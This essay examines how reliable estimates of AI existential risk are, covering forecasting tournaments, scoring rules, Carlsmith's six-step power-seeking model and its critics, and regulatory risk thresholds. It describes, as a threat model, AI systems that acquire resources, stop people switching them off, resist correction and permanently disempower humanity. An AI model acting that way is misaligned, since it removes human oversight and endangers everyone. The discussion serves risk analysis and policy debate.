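Longer track records offer little more help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a study of 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The report adds that there is no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the field against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

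Forecasts in future tournaments might agree more without being more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the 2022 medians are now public. Under reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's answers, a sensible participant would start from the published medians and change them only a little. The estimates would then move closer together even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

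### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent, another puts it at 1 in a million, and the first has the better record on everyday questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this record doesn't make her estimate more believable, because a record of ordinary forecasts barely reflects whether someone exaggerates small risks.

They make the point with two imaginary forecasters. The precise forecaster always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. The cautious forecaster knows it too, but never reports less than 1 percent. The events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take for the precise forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score?

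How much a forecaster gains from precision depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and every other forecast scores below 0. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 percent, and a precise forecaster says 0.1 percent while a cautious one says 1 percent. If the event doesn't happen, they score about −0.001 and −0.010, so the precise forecaster gains 0.009 points on the cautious one. If it does happen, they score about −6.9 and −4.6, so she loses 2.3 points, which cancels her gains from about 250 events that didn't happen. She still comes out ahead in the long run, because the event happens only about once in a thousand times.

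The two forecasters differ on only 1 percent of questions. With ε for the cautious forecaster's lower limit, here 0.01, the precise forecaster's average advantage over all questions is:

ε²/4 = 0.01²/4 = 0.000025 points per question

Luck has a far larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, which means scores typically differ from their average by about 0.32 points. Over N questions, the effect of luck on the average score shrinks to 0.32/√N. It falls to the size of the precise forecaster's advantage, 0.000025 points, only when N reaches (0.32/0.000025)², or about 160 million. Narayanan and Kapoor, who work only in orders of magnitude, estimate about a hundred million questions, or a trillion for the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

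These figures are much too high for a real tournament, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. In a tournament everyone answers the same ones. On 99 percent of the questions, the two then give identical answers and receive identical scores, so luck affects both equally and cancels out. What remains is luck on the few questions where they differ. Averaged over all questions, the typical variation in the difference between their scores is only about ε/2, or 0.005 points. For a 95 percent chance that the precise forecaster wins, her advantage has to be 1.645 times the remaining luck:

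N = (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

The general formula is about 11/ε². The same correction brings the trillion for the Brier score down to about 80,000.

A hundred thousand questions is still more than 600 times as many as the 2022 tournament included. But only about 1,100 of them, those with true probabilities below 1 percent, would help expose the cautious forecaster. If organisers could pick out such questions in advance, they could run a long but feasible test using only those. This wouldn't be feasible for much smaller risks. To expose a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 110,000 questions about events rarer than that, or about 1.1 billion ordinary ones.

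Computers may make tests of this size easier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and a program can answer a hundred thousand questions. Somebody would still have to write the questions and find out the answers, and the events would have to be largely independent. Existing contests are far smaller. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes one in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams had been equally good, luck would have produced a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time.

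Scoring rules also give forecasters a reason to avoid very low numbers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can offset that. The effect also appears with less extreme answers. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 1 in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent. That is an honest answer, but it is 5,000 times the lower value.

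The number of forecasts is thus a smaller obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation suggests, but their other objection is harder to overcome. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record wouldn't persuade anyone, because predicting elections is too unlike predicting aliens. A good record on plane crashes and rare diseases wouldn't help much either, because a forecaster can look up how often those happen.

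### One-off events that forecasters get right

Defenders of forecasting reply that good forecasters predict political events even though every one is unique in some way. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021. By 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, the forecast had reached 70 percent, while commentators were still arguing that Russia would not invade.

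If a forecaster has given a 70 percent chance to hundreds of different events and about 70 percent of them happened, her next 70 percent forecast deserves some trust even if nothing like the event has happened before, because her past forecasts serve as the reference class. Superforecasters earned their name by staying accurate across hundreds of questions on many subjects two years in a row. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such records have been invaluable in geopolitics.

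A forecaster's track record is good evidence about her next forecast if the next question resembles the earlier ones. People forecasting Russia's invasion of Ukraine could see reports of troops gathering at the border, knew of earlier invasions, and had a deadline less than 13 months away. Most of their previous questions had been of the same type. A forecaster estimating the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 has no comparable evidence about how a superintelligent system would behave, and none of her scored forecasts concerned anything similar.

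Tetlock's main argument for using numbers is also much weaker here. The Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* reports his complaint that experts hide behind phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent, so that nobody can prove them wrong. Numbers let other people check forecasts against results. But if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check, and if humanity survives to 2100, the result will barely distinguish the forecasters. Someone who said 1 percent gave survival a 99 percent chance and someone who said 30 percent gave it 70, so survival would favour the first by a ratio of only 99 to 70. The same problem affects forecasts of other very rare events. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that if people forecast a set of one-in-a-billion events, probably none will happen and "You'll never really know who was right."

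Defenders of these estimates can point to forecasts of events that will happen sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasting AI milestones is achievable and useful, because a forecaster who has predicted several milestones well will probably predict the next ones well too. But it is difficult to find milestones that are both easy to score and important. They give the example of a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96 percent. The question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought that this definition made it almost irrelevant to policy.

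To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions, chosen because the answers would change people's estimates of the risk from AI. Such questions can show someone which events should change her mind, but the sceptics and worried participants of 2023 found no short-term question that would settle whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

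The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. But it would mainly show that the experts were better at predicting when advanced AI would arrive, whereas most of the disagreement about extinction was over what such AI would do afterwards.

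The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn in 2030 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from those who don't. If the two groups differ, officials will have their first real evidence for preferring one group's estimates, but they will still have to assume that people who were right about the eight years to 2030 will also be right about the seventy years after it.

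## How the choice of model sets the answer

Forecasters who have no base rate and no relevant track record can still show how they reached a number by breaking catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. Nuclear engineers calculate accident risk in much the same way, but they have failure records for parts such as pumps and valves. AI forecasters rely on judgement both to choose the steps and to estimate every probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

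### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy. It considers only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power over people because their objectives are flawed. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference, so a capable system with a badly chosen goal might try to acquire money and computers and to stop people switching it off. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

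He asks whether a certain kind of AI system will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
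|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
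| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third step especially hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it encounters, and he thought testing would catch many of the failures. At the fifth step, he pointed out that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

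He calls his estimate "highly-unstable". When he put in low and high values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022, he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10 percent.

Changing five of the steps by no more than 12 points each is enough to double the product. If Carlsmith had said 75 percent instead of 65 at steps 1 and 4, 92 instead of 80 at step 2, and 46 instead of 40 at steps 3 and 5, the answer would have been 10.4 percent. A law that applied once his estimate passed 10 percent would have started to apply during those 13 months because one person had revised his estimate.

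### The same steps with other people's numbers

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own estimates, most of them using his steps. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The highest is almost four million times the lowest. This table also gives some of the other estimates, including those of two well-known forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

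| Person | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
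| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Eight of the twelve reviewers gave estimates above 1 percent and four below. With a limit of 10 percent, four estimates would have been above it and eight below.

Most of the gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith comes from steps 3 and 5, where Thorstad doubted that AI systems would tend to seek power and that they could permanently disempower humanity. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40 percent at both steps, his overall figure would have risen from 0.00002 to 0.7 percent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad expands on the first doubt, arguing that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the fear of a takeover.

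Someone could accept that criticism and still reject Thorstad's 0.1 percent, because finding no good argument for a claim is different from having a good argument against it. Thorstad might reply that a claim this specific deserves a very low probability until someone gives good reasons for it. Carlsmith needs much less persuading because he starts from the view that creating agents more intelligent than humans is dangerous on its face. The six steps can't show which starting point is right.

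Kokotajlo's probabilities for the individual steps multiply to 44 percent, but he gave 65 percent as his overall estimate. Reviewers were free to give an overall estimate that differed from the product, and he was one of two who suspected that multiplying so many steps makes the answer too low.

### How many steps to use

If someone assigns a 50 percent probability to each of six steps, the product is 0.5^6, or 1.6 percent. At 90 percent for each step, it is 53 percent. People who want to sound reasonable may choose probabilities closer to 50 percent, and then the result depends heavily on how many steps they are given. Three steps at 50 percent give 12.5 percent, eight times the result for six.

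Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of AI catastrophe, describes a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He warns that a motivated sceptic can make anything look improbable by listing more stages. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspects that this fallacy explains much of Carlsmith's answer.

If the probabilities are correct, splitting a step in two doesn't change the overall chance. A step with a 50 percent chance can be split into two steps with a chance of about 71 percent each, and 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.50. But if people estimate each half separately and say 60 percent because that feels cautious, the overall chance falls to 36 percent.

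Carlsmith anticipated the problem and tried a version with three steps. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent, close to his original answer. That is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and admits he had become used to thinking in six steps.

Soares also tested himself, and got 77 percent with three steps and 69 percent with six. He took the difference as a sign that he was making the mistake too. But eight points is small compared with the gap between his 77 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent, so most of their disagreement must be about AI rather than the number of steps.

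### When one step makes the next more likely

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him a 50 percent chance at each and multiplied the six probabilities. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast, Trump had passed four stages. Two more stages at 50 percent each would have given him a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent, and he went on to win it.

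One surprise doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen. But titotal notes that Silver later accepted his reasoning was at fault, and titotal thinks Silver's mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent. A candidate who does well in the early states is probably strong, so he will probably do well later too.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Imagine that a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one has a 95 percent chance of surviving any stage, and a weak one has a 5 percent chance. Before the race starts, his chance of surviving any particular stage is 50 percent, just as in Silver's forecast. But his chance of surviving all six is:

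0.5 × 0.95^6 + 0.5 × 0.05^6 ≈ 37%

This is 24 times Silver's 1.6 percent. Multiplying the probabilities still works if the forecaster updates them after each stage. Once the candidate has survived the first stage, there is a 95 percent chance that he is strong, so his chance of surviving the second is about 90 percent rather than 50.

Carlsmith asked for the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, so his formula is correct. Yudkowsky worries that people can't estimate those probabilities properly, because they find it hard to imagine being surprised four times in a row and to change their minds as much as they would if the surprises had really happened.

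With AI, people also disagree about whether the fourth step makes the fifth more or less likely. Carlsmith expected a trillion-dollar disaster to frighten governments and companies into action, which would make the next step less likely. He pointed to rich countries turning away from nuclear power after a few accidents. Soares pointed to Covid, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone and, if so, the fourth step almost guarantees the fifth.

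Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this and had been thinking of changing his fifth number. Raising it from 40 to 80 percent would by itself double his answer to 10.3 percent.

### One chain or several routes

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps assumes that catastrophe requires all of them. If six independent events each have a 50 percent chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6 percent (0.5^6) when all six are required, but 98.4 percent (1 − 0.5^6) when any one is enough.

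Real models usually combine the two. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), catastrophe requires that transformative AI arrives (probability p₁) and that AI takes over (p₂). After that, there are two ways for things to go wrong. The AI may have the wrong goals (p₃), or it may have good goals but not let people correct it (p₄). The formula adds the two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the first route contributes 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent, for a total of 18.75 percent. Someone who thought that catastrophe needed all four things to go wrong would multiply the four probabilities and get 6.25 percent, a third as much. Both routes involve an AI takeover, so the formula leaves out the case where a group of people uses an obedient AI to build a weapon.

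Carlsmith also leaves out that case and every other danger except power-seeking. Even for power-seeking, he describes his result as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit his steps. Lifland put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking at 30 percent and the chance of any AI catastrophe at 35 to 40 percent. An official who quoted Carlsmith's 5 percent as the probability of AI catastrophe would leave out every route he hadn't tried to estimate.

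*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding the missing routes can make the estimate too high instead. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 1 percent. The total risk is 9.6 percent. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 5 percent for any route would give each one 5 percent and put the total at 40 percent.

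Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to give a number. They describe several routes to catastrophe, including misaligned AI, misuse by people, failures inside organisations and competition that rushes unsafe systems into use. They argue that multiplying a single set of factors cannot cover every route, because a factor essential to one may hardly matter to another. An AI takeover requires a good deal of autonomy, for example, but a criminal can do great harm with a system that has almost none. The routes also share weaknesses, so nobody can simply estimate each one separately and add the results.

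The estimate also depends on whether the forecaster lists the conditions for catastrophe or for survival. In an example from Soares, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Multiplying cautious-sounding probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival and a 77.5 percent risk of catastrophe. Soares stresses that these aren't his own numbers.

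Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, which is a good reason to distrust the example. He also thinks some events really are chains. Anyone forecasting that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him should multiply the probabilities, and the result will rightly be tiny. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether AI catastrophe is more like that or more like a machine that fails if any one of its many parts breaks. That choice depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which people hoped the model would help them estimate.

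### Ranges instead of single numbers

In *Comments*, Soares and Carlsmith argued about which numbers to put into the steps. Froolow, a health economist, tried instead to account for the whole range of opinion in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked about steps like Carlsmith's but had people assume that human-level AI would be invented, and he set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7 percent. When he asked directly for the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, the average was 23.2 percent.

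Froolow then ran a simulation. For each step, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, so a single run might combine an optimist's view of the incentives with a pessimist's view of the technical problem. It multiplied the answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3 percent, and about one in twenty gave a risk of 50 percent or more. His headline figure, the geometric mean of the odds across all the runs, was 1.6 percent.

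Many of the runs came out low because the steps' probabilities are multiplied, so a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another. If four steps are at 60 percent, one is at 10 percent and the sixth is certain, the result is only 1.3 percent.

Froolow took his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to explain why humans see no sign of alien civilisations even though average estimates suggest there should be many. Readers soon objected to Froolow's use of the geometric mean, because the ordinary average of the same runs was about 9.6 percent.

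A bet with two coins illustrates this. You win if both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2 percent of the time or 98 percent of the time. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 percent. The ordinary average is 25 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent. If you stand to win $80 or lose $20, the bet is worth taking, because at 25 percent you gain $5 on average. Someone who believed the 9 percent figure would turn it down.

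The readers were right about betting, and a government weighing expected harm is in much the same position as the gambler. Froolow replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts and that he cared more about the spread of the results than about either average.

The random mixing causes a separate problem. If an optimist gives every step a 10 percent chance and a pessimist gives every step 99 percent, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, with an ordinary average of 47 percent. When a computer mixes their answers at random, that average falls to 2.6 percent, although neither has changed their mind. Most runs combine some of the optimist's answers with some of the pessimist's, which makes sense only if being wrong about one step is no evidence of who is right about the others.

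Froolow acknowledged this weakness and recalculated the results with each respondent's answers kept together. His survey can therefore produce at least six estimates:

| Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Mixed answers, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mixed answers, ordinary average | 9.6% |
| Each person's own answers, ordinary average | 17.3% |
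| Product of the average answers for the steps | 18.7% |
| Average answer to the direct question | 23.2% |

Three of these would exceed a 10 percent limit and three would not. The same 42 people supplied the answers in every case.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

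P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, she thinks the chance of disaster is still only 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two chances gives one in a million, so her overall estimate should be just over that. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost none of it comes from the report's calculation.

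The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. One analysis of biomedical papers suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

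Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's long survival without allowing for survivorship bias. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected argument still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

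Thorstad's estimate for AI is low enough for the same problem to arise. Suppose a reader finds his reasoning convincing but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is badly wrong, in which case she would accept Carlsmith's 5 percent. Her estimate should be about 0.05 percent, more than 2,000 times Thorstad's. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he is wrong, it should be 0.5 percent. His own figure makes almost no difference to either result. (Thorstad could say that his numbers already allow for mistakes, but then he has to be extremely confident that the allowance is large enough.)

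Very high estimates have the same weakness. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent leaves a 0.01 percent chance of survival. Someone who gives his argument a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving if it is, should put survival at about 0.9 percent, about 90 times his figure. Allowing for such errors barely changes estimates in the middle. *Probing the Improbable* gives the example of a 10 percent risk that becomes 10.001 percent. The formula therefore doesn't help in choosing between Carlsmith's 5 percent and Lifland's 30.

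The formula does raise a problem for any law that requires companies to show that a risk is tiny. Under Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year, a company whose safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would need a second argument showing that the annual risk would be below 1 in 100,000 even if the first was flawed. The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider similarly gave three arguments in turn, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. This works if the arguments are independent, but two safety arguments that rely on the same tests of an AI model could both fail because of one bad test.

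Courts also have to deal with such numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist at the Large Hadron Collider who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The paper argues that a figure this low isn't robust, because the chance that it is wrong is far greater than the risk it describes. A judge who can't follow the physics can still ask how often experts make mistakes in such arguments.

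### What the steps reveal

Jeff Kaufman, whose own calculation Yudkowsky had criticised, defends the use of steps in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He argues that people have little to go on when they estimate something large and uncertain, and that building a model at least makes them think it through. His calculation concerned cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. He had wanted cryonics to work and had planned to sign up if his estimate was high enough, but it wasn't. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters there used steps all the time.

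Breaking an estimate into steps also shows where people disagree. In Froolow's survey, the 14 people who considered themselves experts gave much the same answers as everyone else at most steps. They differed most on whether an AI that had gained some dangerous power would go on to disempower humanity. The experts averaged 76 percent, compared with 57 percent for the whole group. Someone trying to narrow that gap would know to study this question.

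Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer, both put the risk at 2 percent, but for different reasons. Wallace thought there was only a 10 percent chance that the necessary AI systems would be possible by 2070, but was pessimistic about what would happen if they were. The anonymous reviewer was 90 percent sure that they would be possible, but gave only a 10 percent chance that they would do a trillion dollars of damage. If both learned that such systems could be built and kept their other numbers the same, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17 percent and the anonymous reviewer's to 2.5 percent. A law that applied only when the risk exceeded 10 percent would then apply under Wallace's estimate but not under the anonymous reviewer's.

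## What unstable estimates can still be used for

People often act sensibly on a probability they know only roughly. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. The passenger declines the driver's offer to jump the gap in a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

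Her 1 percent estimate could be 40,000 times too high and she would still be right to refuse. If each of them has another 40 years to live, or about 21 million minutes, then saving five minutes justifies at most a 1 in 4 million chance of losing those years.

Defenders of AI catastrophe estimates can argue in the same way. The sceptics' 0.1 percent and the worried group's 25 percent are 250 times apart, but if a decision comes out the same at both figures, nobody has to settle which is right before making it. But the taxi is an easy case because five minutes is worth so little. AI may bring new medicines and great wealth, so some decisions about it depend on whether the risk is nearer 0.1 or 25 percent.

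### How much precision each use needs

*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) distinguishes three purposes for such probabilities. Prediction is the most demanding, because weighing the cost of a safety measure against the harm it prevents requires an accurate figure. To set priorities, officials only need to know which of two risks is larger. Coordination requires even less, since people with different views can get on with other work once they agree on, say, an upper limit. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and judged the methods behind them partly by how useful they were for policy.

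Applied to decisions about AI, the distinction looks roughly like this:

| Use | What officials need to know |
|---|---|
| Justifying research or monitoring | The risk is more than negligible |
| Ranking AI against another danger | Which risk is larger |
| Setting other thresholds | Roughly how large the risk from one route to harm is |
| Deciding when a duty applies | Which side of the legal limit the risk is on |

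Regulators can sometimes rank risks using very rough estimates. Rowe and Beard cite an annual chance of 1 in 10 million for an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. The sceptics' estimate for AI is about 1 in 74,000 per year, which is 135 times higher. An official dividing a budget between the two risks could put AI first without deciding whether the sceptics or the worried group are right. She would still have to overrule some forecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose estimates for AI were lower than the asteroid figure.

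Nuclear war is harder to compare with AI. Rowe and Beard quote a study that gave a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.001 to 7 percent for the annual probability of an accidental nuclear war between the US and Russia. The sceptics' estimate for AI is near the bottom of this range and the worried group's, at about 0.4 percent per year, is well inside it, so either risk could be larger. The outcomes also differ, because a nuclear war could leave most people alive. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to an earlier version of Beard and colleagues' review, Baum (2020) argues that a probability of catastrophe has to take account of severity.

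A wide range may be enough to justify research. Rowe and Beard think policymakers should take a range like the one for nuclear war as a reason to act, because its upper end is so high, and not ignore the risk because so little is known. But people can give a high upper limit just because they know nothing. Someone who has never thought about alien landings might put the chance anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, and no government should fund a defence on that basis. The argument is stronger when the range stays wide after people have studied the question, which is partly true of the range for AI.

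Rowe and Beard also warn that people easily reuse a number for a purpose it doesn't suit. A researcher might give an estimate in an interview to show concern, and an official might later use it in a cost-benefit calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to give no number when the aim is only to signal concern. Although they strongly disagree with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, they praise its bluntness in calling extinction risk from AI a global priority without giving a probability.

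### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give probabilities a larger role, using them to set the capability thresholds that guide companies' decisions. Officials or companies first choose the most risk they will accept. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI's abilities could lead to harm, and work out how capable the AI would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check whether new models reach it.

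Suppose a company may raise the annual chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by no more than 0.01 percentage points. If ten groups a year try, its model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.001 points. If a hundred groups try, the limit falls to about 0.0001 points. The limit for each group therefore depends on how many groups are trying. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of that number, but AI companies usually don't.

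Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. A limit on risk concerns the harm itself, whereas a badly chosen capability threshold can hold back a harmless model. Officials can measure cyberattacks and biological attacks on one scale, such as expected deaths, so that companies don't guard heavily against one and neglect the other. A company that sets its limit in advance can't wait for the result and then call it acceptable. Engineers can also choose the cheapest way to get below the limit.

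Capability thresholds set without any estimate of risk can be too vague to enforce consistently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes this problem with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, though they do identify a real danger. Established risk management starts by deciding how much risk is acceptable, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit established frameworks.

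On the other side, Koessler and colleagues give most weight to how hard the risks are to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts don't understand well why AI systems fail. AI also has so many uses that a law would have to specify which harms a developer is responsible for. And a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Regulators could ask separate assessors to judge each step of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, which would make it harder to aim for a particular total. But assessors who see only one step may overlook how it depends on the others.

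Even with perfect estimates, regulators would still have to choose a limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances sets the unacceptable annual probability at 1 in 10,000. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels sets it at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

They therefore want risk estimates only to inform decisions for now. If an estimate exceeds the limit, for example, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or test the model more thoroughly. A duty to notify is still a legal duty, but if the estimate were wrong, the company would only have to send a letter or spend a few weeks on testing. The same error does far more damage when it stops a company's work or lets through a model that should have been stopped.

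### Numerical limits for developers

Stuart Russell wants to go further and require developers to meet a numerical limit on risk. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes 1 in 10 million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction is worse, so he sets its acceptable chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that "our AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

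The limit is a judgement about what risk people should accept, so setting it needs no forecast, but concluding that AI exceeds it does. Russell's multiples imply that the present risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or roughly 10 percent over a century. The sceptics' estimate would put AI only about 1,400 to 14,000 times over the limit.

Russell's starting point is also much stricter than the 1 in 10,000 per year that US nuclear regulators use as a guideline for damage to a reactor core. If he had started from that figure and tightened it by the same factors, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The sceptics' estimate of 1 in 74,000 would still be too high. So his claim that the risk is unacceptable holds even if the numbers change a lot.

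Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. PC Gamer quotes Tegmark as saying "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and gives his own estimate as 90 percent.

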